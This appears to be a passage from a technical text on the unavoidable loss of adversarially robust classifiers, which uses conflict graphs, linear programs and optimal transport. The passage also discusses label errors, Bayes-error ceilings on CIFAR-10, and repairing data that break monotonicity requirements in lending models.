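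The matching also gives a smallest cover. Paths start at each unmatched A example and follow edges that are alternately outside and inside the matching. The A examples that these paths miss and the B examples that they reach form the cover. At radius 0.6, the path runs from 1.6 to 1.0 to 0, so the cover is 1.0. At 0.75, every A example is matched, so there are no paths and the cover is 0 and 1.6. Other pairs, such as 1.0 and 3.0, also form covers at this radius, so the graph determines how many examples must be given up, but often not which ones.

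A classifier may still correctly classify an example it gives up, as long as the input is unchanged. At radius 0.55, the balls around 0 and 1.6 leave a gap between 0.55 and 1.05 where the classifier can predict B, so it can be correct at 1.0 but not throughout the ball around 1.0. At radius 0.6, the ball around 1.6 reaches 1.0, so the classifier must misclassify that example even when the input is unchanged.

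### Two classes of images

Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7 in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they measured the distance between every two images from different classes, marked the pairs within 2ε and computed the best pairing. They used Euclidean distance because the classes were too well separated under the largest-change norm to give an interesting result. Adversarial training stopped converging above a radius of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10.

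Contradictions cannot explain the failure on CIFAR-10. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021) repeated the computation with 5,000 images per class in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* and found no forced loss on CIFAR-10 up to a radius of about 4.0. On MNIST, forced loss begins at a radius of about 3.0, so contradictions may have contributed to the failure there.

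The 2021 study computes the forced loss for cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training. The loss is −log q for an example whose correct label receives probability q. With an attacker, q is the lowest probability that label receives anywhere within the radius. Two examples joined by an edge share an input within the radius, so their values of q can add up to at most 1. In the five-point example at radius 0.6, the best choice is q = 2/3 at 0 and 1.6, q = 1/3 at 1.0, and q = 1 at the other two points, which gives an average loss of about 0.38. The classifier splits its probability between A and B, whereas under the plain error count it could misclassify only the example at 1.0.

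A general-purpose solver took more than 10,000 seconds to solve this problem on CIFAR-10 at radii above 5.6. Bhagoji and colleagues wrote an algorithm that repeatedly splits the graph by solving maximum-flow problems, and it ran up to 3,000 times faster.

At very large radii, most of a network's loss can be unavoidable. On Fashion-MNIST at radius 5.0, adversarial training reached a cross-entropy of 0.451 on the training images, and no classifier could have gone below 0.401. Training on softened labels derived from the optimal probabilities lowered the network's loss to 0.419. An engineer who saw only the 0.451 might keep looking for a better training method, even though it could reduce the loss by at most 0.05.

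### Three or more classes

With three classes, checking pairs of examples is no longer enough, because every two balls can overlap without all three sharing a point. Suppose three examples, one from each class, lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1. Under Euclidean distance, any two of their balls overlap once the radius reaches 0.5, but all three share a point only once it reaches 1/√3 (about 0.577), the distance from each corner to the centre.

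At radius 0.55, every pair of examples conflicts, so a deterministic classifier can keep only one of the three, and its loss is 2/3. A randomised classifier can do better if the attacker has to choose the input before the classifier draws its answer. Where two balls overlap, it returns each of the two classes with probability 1/2. Each example then gets its correct label with probability at least 1/2 throughout its ball, so the loss is 1/2. At radius 0.6, the centre lies in all three balls. The probabilities of the three labels there add up to at most 1, so the loss is 2/3 for both kinds of classifier.

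For a safety specification, the deterministic count is usually the relevant one. The randomised classifier has the lower average loss, but it doesn't guarantee the right answer for any of the three examples, while the deterministic classifier guarantees it for one.

Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, record these overlaps in a conflict hypergraph. A hyperedge is like an edge but can join any number of points. Here it joins examples with different labels whose balls all share an input, and each single example also counts as a hyperedge. Let p_v be the weight of example v, with all weights adding up to 1, and let q_v be the lowest probability that its label receives within the radius. The best accuracy under attack is the solution of a linear program:

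maximise Σ p_v q_v subject to: q_v ≥ 0 for every example v, and the sum of q_v over each hyperedge is at most 1.

The forced loss is 1 minus this maximum. The constraints are necessary because the class probabilities at a shared input cannot sum to more than 1. They are also sufficient, because at any input a classifier can give each class the largest q_v among that class's examples whose balls contain the input. The chosen examples, one per class, form a hyperedge, so these probabilities sum to at most 1, and any remainder can go to an arbitrary class.

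Every linear program has a dual with the same optimal value, and here it describes the attacker:

minimise Σ z_e subject to: z_e ≥ 0 for every hyperedge e, and for each example v, the z_e of the hyperedges containing v add up to at least p_v.

The attacker moves the examples of a hyperedge to an input they share, and z_e is the weight moved there from each example. In the triangle at radius 0.55, each example has weight 1/3, and the attacker sends half of it to each of its two overlaps. So z_e is 1/6 for each of the three pairs, which totals 1/2. The two classes at each overlap are equally likely, so the classifier is right at most half the time. In the five-point example at radius 0.75, the dual solution has z_e = 1/5 for each of the two matched pairs and for 3.4 alone. The total is 3/5, which matches the 60 percent accuracy found above.

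A deterministic classifier must set every q_v to 0 or 1, so it keeps a set of examples with no edges between them. With two classes, the linear program always has an optimal solution of this form. With three or more, it may not, and finding the largest such set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the dataset. The difference comes from rings of odd length, which cannot occur with two classes because the graph is then bipartite. For example, five examples from three classes can form a ring in which each conflicts only with its two neighbours. A deterministic classifier keeps at most two of them, while a randomised one can set every q_v to 1/2, for a total of 2.5. Such rings can also arise in the largest-change norm, even though its balls are boxes and boxes that overlap pairwise always share a common point.

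Because the exact loss can be infeasible to compute, Dai and colleagues bound it from above and below. Leaving out hyperedges above a certain size removes constraints and gives a lower bound. The upper bound comes from putting the examples in random order and keeping each one that comes before all its neighbours. An example with d neighbours is kept with probability 1/(d + 1), so some order keeps at least as many examples as the sum of these probabilities. In the five-point example at radius 0.75, the sum is about 2.67, so at least three examples can be kept, which is also the exact maximum.

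### Forced loss and trained networks

Dai and colleagues computed the exact forced loss for three classes of MNIST (the digits 1, 4 and 7) and three of CIFAR-10 (planes, birds and ships), with 1,000 training images per class and Euclidean distance. They also trained networks on the same images with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, and then attacked the networks. On CIFAR-10, the networks' loss was still near 0.6 at a radius where the forced loss was close to 0.

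For the three MNIST digits, the forced loss rises steeply once the radius passes 2.5:

| Radius | All training images | 1,000 training images per class | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.45% | 0.20% | 0.25% |
| 2.5 | 2.6% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| 3.0 | 11.0% | 8.8% | 7.7% |
| 3.5 | 25.9% | 22.8% | 21.8% |
| 4.0 | not computed | 40.8% | 39.9% |

With all ten classes and the full training sets, the exact program was too large, but the two bounds nearly met at commonly used radii. On MNIST, the best networks with proven robustness on a public leaderboard had a loss of 0.27 at radius 1.52 and 0.44 at radius 2.0. On CIFAR-10, the best had a loss of 0.6 at radius 1.0 and 0.8 at radius 2.0. Dai and colleagues give the forced loss as 0 in all four cases, although their three-digit results put it slightly above 0 on MNIST at radius 2.0. Poor generalisation probably explains some of the gap, since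 leaderboards normally score test images. The three-class experiment compares both losses on training images, so poor generalisation cannot explain the gap there.

So contradictions in the data do not explain the networks' errors on their own training sets at these radii. Dai and colleagues suggest that the networks may lack the capacity to fit the data robustly or that the optimisation may fail. On the three CIFAR-10 classes, larger networks helped only at radius 1, the smallest they tried.

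The same conclusion holds for the largest-change norm. Given the separations in the previous section, the conflict graphs of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets have no edges at the usual radii. On SVHN, Yang and colleagues excluded 3 of 73,257 training images, so the forced loss is at most 0.004 percent.

Overlaps of three or more balls had very little effect. At radius 3, the CIFAR-10 training set has about 3 million three-way and 10 million four-way hyperedges, and none of them changed the computed bound. In the three-class problems, adding the three-way hyperedges made a visible difference only when the forced loss exceeded about 0.4. A solution that satisfies all the pairwise constraints can break a three-way constraint only if all three values of q_v lie strictly between 0 and 1, since a value of 1 forces the other two to 0, and a value of 0 leaves a pair that sums to at most 1. At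 small radii, few examples have such intermediate values.

Ignoring the larger overlaps also saves a lot of time. For CIFAR-10 at radius 4, the program took about three minutes with pairs alone and almost three hours with three-way overlaps added. With four-way overlaps as well, it did not finish within a day.

### Faster and more general methods

*An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) bounds the error from leaving out large overlaps. If the program keeps only overlaps of up to L examples, each unit of weight that the best attack puts on an omitted overlap of k examples raises the computed accuracy by at most k/L − 1. In the triangle at radius 0.6, the best attack puts weight 1/3 on the three-way overlap. With L = 2, the error is therefore at most 1/6. The actual error equals this bound, since the pairwise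 answer is 1/2 and the true accuracy is 1/3.

They also replace the linear program with a smoothed version that a simple iterative method, the Sinkhorn algorithm, can solve. In their experiments, it was much faster at large radii and gave answers slightly below the exact loss. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 samples with 100 images in each of ten classes, the results with two-way and three-way overlaps were nearly identical as long as the forced loss stayed below 0.3. García Trillos and colleagues propose using such curves to choose a radius before training, since adversarial training at several radii takes a lot of computation. They regard a forced loss of 20 percent as a sign that the radius is too large.

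*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends the optimal-transport approach to cross-entropy and other convex losses with any number of classes. It also covers attackers who are penalized according to how far they move an input, rather than limited to a fixed radius. For a finite dataset, the problem remains a finite convex program, and leaving out large overlaps still gives a valid lower bound.

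All these computations describe the examples at hand, and the forced loss for the distribution they came from can be higher. In the 2021 study, Bhagoji and colleagues found that the forced loss rises as the sample grows, because more examples create more conflicts. On artificial data drawn from two 100-dimensional Gaussian distributions, the samples showed no conflict at small radii even though the distributions overlapped. The gap between the forced loss for the sample and for the distributions widened with the number of dimensions. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) uses optimal transport to derive central limit theorems for adversarial training.

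### Deleting the conflicts before training

One way to give up examples is to delete them before training, which Yang and colleagues call adversarial pruning. Their method builds the conflict graph, deletes a smallest vertex cover and trains on the rest. With three or more classes, they suggest an approximation that deletes at most twice as many examples as necessary. The standard way is to pick any remaining edge, delete both ends and repeat until no edges remain. Every cover must contain at least one end of each chosen edge, which gives the factor of two. In the five-point example at radius 0.75, starting with the edge between 1.0 and 1.6 deletes two examples, the minimum, while starting with the edge between 0 and 1.0 can lead to deleting four.

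After pruning, at least one function is correct throughout the radius around every remaining example. Whether the trained classifier is such a function depends on the training method. The nearest-neighbour rule always produces one, for the reason given in the previous section. Decision trees, random forests and neural networks still need verification.

The guarantee does not cover the deleted examples, and the classifier may consistently predict the wrong label near them. In the five-point example at radius 0.6, pruning deletes the example at 1.0, and the classifier then predicts A everywhere within 0.6 of it. A verifier that checks only whether the prediction stays constant would report this input as robust, although its label was B. If B meant "obstacle ahead", the classifier would give no warning there. Weighting the examples can prevent this. If the example at 1.0 weighs more than those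 at 0 and 1.6 together, the minimum-weight cover deletes those two and keeps the one at 1.0. With two classes, a maximum-flow algorithm finds the minimum-weight cover efficiently.

The natural target is the classifier most likely to be both correct and robust on a new input. Yang and colleagues define this classifier and argue that pruning approximates it when the sample represents the source distribution, but they do not prove that the approximation converges. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) gives large-sample guarantees for nearest-neighbour and kernel classifiers trained on pruned data.

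Yang and colleagues tested pruning with a radius of 0.3 on nine two-class datasets with features scaled between 0 and 1. They measured the average distance from a test input to the nearest input with a different prediction. Pruning increased this distance for every classifier and dataset, by factors of 1.19 to 4.69 for the nearest-neighbour rule. Adversarial training usually reduced it for nearest-neighbour classifiers. These factors leave out the loss in accuracy, because the average includes only test inputs that the classifier gets right, and a classifier that always gave the same answer would have an infinite score.

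The evidence for neural networks is less encouraging. Dai and colleagues removed the CIFAR-10 examples that even the optimal classifier could not always get right at radius 3 and trained a network on the rest. Its loss on the whole training set, including the removed examples, was 0.64, compared with 0.57 for a network trained on all the examples.

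## Wrong, duplicate and ambiguous labels

An edge in the conflict graph shows that two examples with different labels are too close together for the radius, but not why. One of the labels may be wrong. The same image may appear twice under different labels, or an image may be so unclear that competent people disagree about its label. Both labels may also be right, in which case the radius is too large. A solver handles all these cases the same way, though each needs a different remedy.

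### Mistakes, duplicates and disagreement

Suppose an image of a handwritten digit has the label 3. If everyone who looks at it sees an 8, the label is a mistake, and correcting it removes the conflict at no cost. If the data contain the image twice, once as a 3 and once as an 8, the two copies conflict at every radius. Even without a robustness requirement, every classifier gets one copy wrong until someone corrects or deletes it. If 60 percent of people read the image as a 3 and 40 percent as an 8, there is nothing to correct. When such images keep arriving with labels in those proportions, the best classifier answers 3 and is wrong 40 percent of the time. Averaging this unavoidable error over all inputs gives the Bayes error:

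Bayes error = average over inputs x of (1 − probability of the most likely label at x).

Yang and colleagues restored the separation in SVHN by removing only three examples: two copies of one image with different labels, and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet had three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images.

Ambiguity is harder to find because most data sets record one label per image. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, prove that the Bayes error is positive only if some input occurs with two different labels, so a data set of distinct images, each with one label, has no Bayes error, however unclear the images are. Measuring ambiguity takes several labels per image. CIFAR-10H, which Peterson, Battleday and colleagues introduced in *Human Uncertainty Makes Classification More Robust* (2019), has about 50 human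 judgments for each CIFAR-10 test image. Zhang and Sun note that people disagreed about more than a third of the images and take this as evidence that the labels are uncertain. But careless answers could explain much of the disagreement. If each judgment has a 1 percent chance of being a slip, about 39 percent of images will have at least one slip among their 50 judgments.

A label can be predictable even when people really disagree about it. Zhang and Sun estimate Bayes errors of 3.1 to 5.2 percent for CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST. If they are right, ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 could not exceed 96.9 percent. But Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) that the best networks reach about 100 percent. People may hesitate over a blurry 32-by-32-pixel image that still contains enough detail to determine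 its label.

Labeling mistakes are much more common than conflicts. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that at least 3.3 percent of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used test sets, and at least 6 percent in ImageNet's validation set. The conflict graph misses most of these mistakes, because a mislabeled image has an edge only if an image with a different label lies within 2ε of it. On CIFAR-10 at the usual radius, the graph has no edges, so it misses all of them. A network can fit wrong labels robustly, just as it can fit random ones. A verifier would then prove that the network gives the wrong answer throughout the ball around each mislabeled image.

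### What one wrong label costs

Suppose an example z from class A is mislabeled as B, and 200 correctly labeled A examples lie within 2ε of it. The graph has 200 edges at z, but giving up z removes them all, so the forced loss is one example.

A wrong label does more harm if training continues until the network fits every label. The network then returns B at z, so every A input within ε of z has a misclassified point within its own radius. If 0.1 percent of all inputs lie that close to z, one wrong label lowers robust accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, no matter how large the training set is. Ordinary accuracy may hardly change, because the region around z where the network returns B can be tiny.

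Collecting more data with the same rate of mistakes makes this worse. Divide the inputs into cells no wider than ε, each containing a share p of them. If a fraction η of the labels is wrong at random, the chance that none of n training examples is a mislabeled one in a given cell is

(1 − ηp)ⁿ ≈ e^(−ηpn).

With η = 1 percent and p = 0.1 percent, about 39 percent of cells contain a wrong label when n is 50,000, and over 99 percent do when n is 500,000. In each of those cells, a network that fits all the labels is not robust at any correctly labeled input. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) prove a result of this kind in *How Benign Is Benign Overfitting?*. Paleka and Sanyal (2022) extend it to arbitrary data distributions in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*. They prove that random mistakes do nearly as much harm as the same number of mistakes placed by an adversary,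 and give evidence that people's typical mistakes do less harm than random ones.

The argument requires correctly labeled inputs within ε of mislabeled ones, and standard image datasets have few of these. No CIFAR-10 test image lies within 0.220, seven times the usual radius, of a training image with a different label. A wrong label can therefore harm robustness on those test images only if the network extends the wrong answer far beyond the mislabeled image. Paleka and Sanyal argue that a learning method's bias toward certain kinds of functions can amplify the effect in this way.

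### Perturbations that change the class

A radius can be too large even when every label is right. In an extreme case, pixels range from 0 to 1 and the radius is 0.5 in the largest-change norm. A grey image with every pixel at 0.5 is then within the radius of every image, so examples from any two classes conflict. At smaller radii, the examples may not conflict, but the ball around an image may still contain pictures that people would put in another class. The conflict graph cannot show this because it includes only the collected examples.

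In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small changes to images until people assigned them a new class, while networks with proven robustness kept the old one. The networks satisfied their specification on these images but were wrong by human judgment.

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how often this happens on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. Their best network classified 73.71 percent of the 10,000 test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Three people and GPT-4 then labeled the 2,629 attacked images that fooled the network. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labeled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39 percent of those, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the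 network. The rest showed no clear object.

The people did 25 percent worse on the attacked images than on the clean versions, so the attack caused much of the difficulty. If they had labeled all the remaining test images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would have been 90.46 percent. Bartoldson and colleagues separately extrapolated how network accuracy grows with model size and data, and found that it levels off near 90 percent. Excluding the invalid images raises their network's accuracy from 73.71 to 79.49 percent.

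These figures are rough. All three people belonged to the research team, and some of the 727 images may have been unclear before the attack. But the attack targeted a network, and an attack designed to confuse people might change the apparent class of more images.

If the estimate is about right, roughly 7 percent of the test images have nearby pictures for which the usual specification requires a questionable answer. A network could still satisfy the specification, because CIFAR-10's training data allow radii up to 0.106, but it would have to keep the original label on pictures that people see as something else or cannot recognise. Such pictures may become more common as networks improve. Bartoldson and colleagues review earlier experiments in which attacks on ordinary networks misled people only when they had little time to look, while attacks on robust networks misled them more easily.

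### The Bayes-error ceiling

Zhang and Sun argue that uncertainty near class boundaries limits the certified accuracy of every classifier. For CIFAR-10, they put the limit at 67.49 percent when each pixel value can change by at most two levels out of 255 (an L-infinity radius of 2/255).

They first blur the data by moving each input to a random point within the radius and keeping its label. This is equivalent to convolving the density of each class with a uniform density over the ball. A classifier that is wrong at a random point in the ball is wrong somewhere in the ball, so its robust error is at least as large as its error on the blurred data. That error is at least the Bayes error of the blurred distribution.

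Blurring can only increase the Bayes error, and the increase depends on the shape of the classes. A radius of 0.15 raised the error from 8.54 to 9.24 percent on Moons, a synthetic data set of two interlocking crescents, and from 5.39 to 9.66 percent on Chan, another synthetic data set whose densities change more sharply.

To compute the ceiling, Zhang and Sun then assign each blurred input its most likely class. They count an input as lost if a region assigned to another class lies within the radius. For the other inputs, they count as lost the probability that the label differs from the most likely class. On Moons, this gives a ceiling of 85.72 percent, and a network trained for certification reached 84.24 percent.

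This further step can overstate the loss, because it applies the radius twice. Take one example of class A at 0, one of class B at 1, and a radius of 0.4. Blurring spreads A evenly from −0.4 to 0.4 and B evenly from 0.6 to 1.4. The blurred classes do not overlap, so the Bayes error is correctly zero. But the blurred A inputs above 0.2 are within 0.4 of the B region, and the blurred B inputs below 0.8 are within 0.4 of the A region. The formula counts both groups as lost, a quarter of the total. Yet a classifier that switches from A to B at 0.5 is correct throughout both balls, so the forced loss is zero. In effect, the formula requires classes to be 3ε apart when 2ε is enough. In a follow-up, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024), they present the same formula as the exact minimum error over all classifiers, which this example contradicts. (The follow-up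 also shows that the ceiling rises if a small share of each ball may receive a different answer.)

### Why finite data give a forced loss of zero

On the CIFAR-10 training set, the forced loss at 2/255 is zero, since δ/2 is more than 13 times that radius. Zhang and Sun's formula would also give zero if applied directly to the training images, because 3ε is about 0.024 and the closest images with different labels are 0.212 apart. Their predicted loss of 32.51 percent must therefore come from how they estimate the class densities.

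They use kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump around each training image and adds up the bumps for each class. Bumps can overlap even when the images are far apart. With the same examples, changing the width of the bumps changes how much they overlap and therefore the estimated Bayes error. Suppose the only examples are again A at 0 and B at 1, and the bumps are Gaussian. The estimated error is 16 percent with a standard deviation of 0.5, 2.3 percent with 0.25, and practically zero with 0.1.

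The forced loss of the training set has the opposite weakness, because a finite sample can miss an overlap that exists in the source, as the experiments with 100-dimensional Gaussian distributions in the previous section showed. Zhang and Sun make a similar objection to studies that find image data well separated. They argue that taking and compressing a photograph loses information, so some uncertainty is unavoidable. For example, a picture that looks like a cat could be the back of a dog. A forced loss of zero on the sample therefore does not establish zero for the source, but their argument does not support 32.51 percent either.

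An error in the estimated distribution carries over to the ceiling. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound for classifiers that use an approximate model of their data. Certified accuracy on the true distribution can be at most √(K/2) lower than on the model, where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model. The same reasoning works in the other direction, so a ceiling computed from an estimated distribution could be too low by up to √(K/2). A divergence of 0.002 allows an error of 3.2 percentage points. A density estimate from 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with 3,072 dimensions, is unlikely to be that accurate.

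### Networks above the ceiling

A classifier with more than 67.49 percent certified accuracy at the same radius would be direct evidence against the ceiling, but whether one exists depends on what counts as certified.

Deterministic verifiers prove robustness for each image with certainty. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report the highest result of this kind in their comparison. They train a "teacher" network on attacked images, then train a second network to imitate it while keeping the ranges of possible outputs narrow enough for a verifier to handle.

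Randomised smoothing gives statistical proofs instead. The classifier adds Gaussian noise to an image many times and returns the class that its base network predicts most often. If the top class has probability p_A under noise of standard deviation σ, and the next has p_B, the answer cannot change within a Euclidean radius of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, probabilities of 96 and 4 percent give a radius of about 0.438. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, point out that a Euclidean radius also guarantees robustness in the largest-change norm. Changing all 3,072 values by 2/255 moves an image by 2√3072/255, or about 0.435, so a certificate at 0.435 covers every change the ceiling allows. The probabilities come from sampling,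 and Salman and colleagues accept a 0.1 percent chance of wrongly certifying an image. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) applies smoothing to a classifier built from an image generator and reports results at a Euclidean radius of 0.5.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Evidence of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Melis and colleagues, final network | 65.08% | proof for each image |
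| Ceiling of Zhang and Sun | 67.49% | estimated class densities |
| Salman and colleagues | 68.2% | statistical proof, full test set |
| *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* | 70.7% | statistical proof, 512 test images |
| Melis and colleagues, teacher | 72.41% | withstood AutoAttack, no proof |
| Emmanouilidis and colleagues | 78.2% | estimated rate of change, Euclidean radius 0.5 |

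No deterministic certificate in the comparison exceeds the ceiling, but the smoothed classifier from 2019 did so five years before Zhang and Sun published the ceiling. Their theory covers every classifier and certification method, so the smoothed classifiers are evidence against it. Sampling error in the choice of test images is about 0.5 percentage points for the full test set and 2 points for 512 images, so both results are only roughly one and a half standard errors above the ceiling. However, both certificates cover many changes that the ceiling does not consider, so accuracy against the permitted changes alone may be higher.

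The highest figure, 78.2 percent, is weaker evidence. Emmanouilidis and colleagues need a limit on how fast their network's internal representation can change, and they estimate it with a sampling method called CLEVER. If the estimate is too low, the certified radius is too large.

The teacher network shows that deterministic certificates may lag for reasons unrelated to the data. It withstood attack on 72.41 percent of the test images, but the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images it tried within its 1,000-second limit. The final network was easier to verify but withstood attack on only 68.39 percent. Bartoldson and colleagues' network withstood attack on 73.71 percent at four times the radius, where Zhang and Sun's ceiling would be even lower. Attacks can miss harmful changes, so this result does not disprove the ceiling, but they would have to miss many for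 the ceiling to hold.

Given these results, 67.49 percent is an unreliable estimate rather than a limit. The best statistical certificate suggests that the forced loss on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is at most about 29 percent, subject to sampling error, and the true value could be far lower.

### Deciding whether the label or the radius is wrong

When a data set has few conflicts, people can inspect all of them. For each conflicting pair, a reviewer needs to see both examples and an input within the radius of both, such as their midpoint. If one example clearly belongs to the other's class, it is mislabeled. If the two examples are identical, the reviewer has to decide which label to keep, or whether the image is too ambiguous for either. If both labels are clearly right, the radius is too large for that pair, and changing a label to remove the conflict would make that label wrong.

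At larger radii there may be millions of edges, so reviewers need to decide which examples to check first. A good place to start is an example that conflicts with many others, all from one class and none in conflict with each other. The mislabeled example z, with its 200 edges, has this pattern. A correctly labeled rare case also has it, such as the only photograph of an obstacle among hundreds of similar photographs of an empty road, so reviewers need to check the label before deciding whether to delete the example.

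Having several people label the image independently, without seeing the recorded label, helps separate mistakes from ambiguity. If nine out of ten agree on a class other than the recorded one, the recorded label is probably wrong. A six-to-four split is harder to interpret, because the standard error is about 15 percentage points with ten people, compared with about 7 points with 50. Reviewers should also label the shared input, since a radius can be too large even if everyone agrees about the two original images.

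Software can search for mistakes that cause no conflicts. Northcutt and colleagues used confident learning, which flags an example when its recorded label disagrees with the confident prediction of a model that was not trained on that example. People then checked the flagged examples and found that, on average, only 51 percent were real errors. Automatically deleting or relabeling everything flagged would therefore have removed or changed almost as many correct labels as wrong ones. Correct labels on rare examples are especially at risk, because the model has seen few similar examples.

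Using a general-purpose model as an extra reviewer has a similar problem. In Bartoldson and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 correctly labeled 44 percent of the attacked images that their network had misclassified, while the three people averaged about 64 percent. Newer models may do better, but a model can make the same mistakes as the network under review, so its agreement with that network is weak evidence that a label is wrong.

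## Monotonicity requirements that the labels break

A robustness radius causes a conflict only between examples that lie close together. A monotonicity requirement can cause one between examples at any distance. Under such a requirement, the output must not fall when certain chosen features rise and all other features stay the same. (For a feature that should lower the output, such as debt in a loan decision, reverse the sign of the feature first.)

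The wildfire detector's confidence must not fall as the fire grows more intense, which is a monotonicity requirement motivated by safety. In lending, the law comes close to requiring monotonicity. The Basel rules on bank capital require banks to validate their models of default risk and explain them to supervisors. European data protection law requires lenders to give customers information about the logic of certain automated decisions. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) describes these rules as strong incentives for interpretable models. Neither rule mentions monotonicity, but a bank would struggle to defend a model that refuses an applicant because her income went up.

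### When a monotone function fits the labels

Write x ≤ x′ if x′ is at least as high as x in every chosen feature and equal to x in all the others. A function f is monotone if x ≤ x′ always implies f(x) ≤ f(x′). Some monotone function fits the labels y₁, …, y_N at the points x₁, …, x_N exactly when every pair of examples satisfies

if x_i ≤ x_j, then y_i ≤ y_j.

The condition is necessary because a monotone function that fits the labels has y_i = f(x_i) ≤ f(x_j) = y_j. To see that it is sufficient, define

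f(x) = the highest label among the examples x_i with x_i ≤ x,

and let f(x) be the lowest possible label if there are no such examples. When x ≤ x′, every example below x is also below x′, so the highest label cannot fall and f is monotone. At a labeled point x_j, the example itself is in the set, so f(x_j) is at least y_j. By the condition, no other example in the set has a label above y_j, so f(x_j) = y_j.

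This function gives each input the lowest label that monotonicity allows. The highest allowed label is the lowest label among the examples above the input. *Nearest Neighbour Classification with Monotonicity Constraints* (Duivesteijn and Feelders, 2008) lets the nearest neighbours vote on a label between these two limits. Each prediction is then consistent with the training examples, but two new inputs can still get labels in the wrong order. To prevent this, the classifier has to store every prediction and treat it as a further example.

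A pair that breaks the condition is a violating pair. Two identical examples with different labels always form one.

### Four applicants

Suppose a lender scores applicants on income and length of credit history, and approval must be monotone in both. The lender's records contain four decisions: (1,1) approved, (2,2) refused, (3,2) refused and (2,3) approved. There are two violating pairs:

- (1,1) approved and (2,2) refused
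- (1,1) approved and (3,2) refused

The other comparable pairs satisfy the requirement, and (3,2) and (2,3) cannot be compared because each is higher in one feature. Both violating pairs contain (1,1), so changing that label to "refused" removes both violations. The function defined above then approves an applicant exactly when income is at least 2 and credit history is at least 3.

If approval only has to be monotone in income, there is nothing to repair, because the only two applicants with equal credit histories are (2,2) and (3,2), and the lender refused both. In general, the fewer features a requirement covers, the fewer pairs of examples it constrains. If even one uncovered feature is continuous, two examples will hardly ever have exactly the same value for it, so the labels will hardly ever contradict the requirement.

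### The fewest labels to change

With two classes, every violating pair consists of an approved example and a refused one above it, so the graph of violating pairs is bipartite. As with robustness conflicts, the minimum number of label changes is the size of the smallest vertex cover, which a matching algorithm finds quickly. The examples outside the cover satisfy the condition, and a monotone function that fits them gives new labels for those in the cover.

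If some label changes are worse than others, each can be given a weight, and a minimum cut finds the repair with the lowest total weight. The graph links a source to each approved example and each refused example to a sink, and the capacity of each link is the weight of changing that label. A link that cannot be cut joins each violating pair, so any cut that separates the source from the sink changes at least one label in every such pair. For the four applicants, if turning an approval into a refusal has more than twice the weight of the reverse, the repair with the lowest total weight approves both (2,2) and (3,2).

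With three or more ordered classes, the graph is no longer bipartite. For instance, three examples in rising order with the labels 3, 2 and 1 form three violating pairs. Going from two classes to three makes the exact problem NP-hard for robustness but not for monotonicity, because monotonicity violations are transitive. If b is above a but has a lower label, and c is above b but has a lower label than b, then a and c also form a violating pair.

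*Two polynomial algorithms for relabeling non-monotone data* (Feelders, Velikova and Daniels, 2006) uses this property. It builds on an observation by Rademaker, De Baets and De Meyer that the labels to keep are those of the largest set of examples without a violating pair. A minimum-flow algorithm finds this set in O(N³) time. By Dilworth's theorem, the size of the set equals the smallest number of chains needed to cover all the examples, where every two examples in a chain form a violating pair. A repair can keep at most one label per chain, so finding a cover with as many chains as kept labels confirms that no repair can keep more.

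Simpler methods can change more labels than necessary. Suppose one approved applicant lies below three refused ones, and each of the three also has a separate approved applicant below it. A greedy method that first relabels the applicant in the most violations changes four labels, although changing the three refusals is enough. *Repairing non-monotone ordinal data sets by changing class labels* (Pijls and Potharst, 2014) gives a fast method that may also change too many labels, and an exact one that saves time by searching only the examples in violating pairs.

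There is often more than one best repair, and Stout (2021), in *L0 Isotonic Regression With Secondary Objectives*, points out that there can be exponentially many. If examples in rising order have the labels 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, each out-of-order pair can be repaired by raising one label or lowering the other. Stout suggests choosing the repair that moves the labels least. Pijls and Potharst distinguish "optimistic" repairs, which favour high labels, from "pessimistic" ones, which favour low labels. Where a high label means "safe to proceed", the pessimistic repair is the cautious choice.

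### Ordered classes and numeric targets

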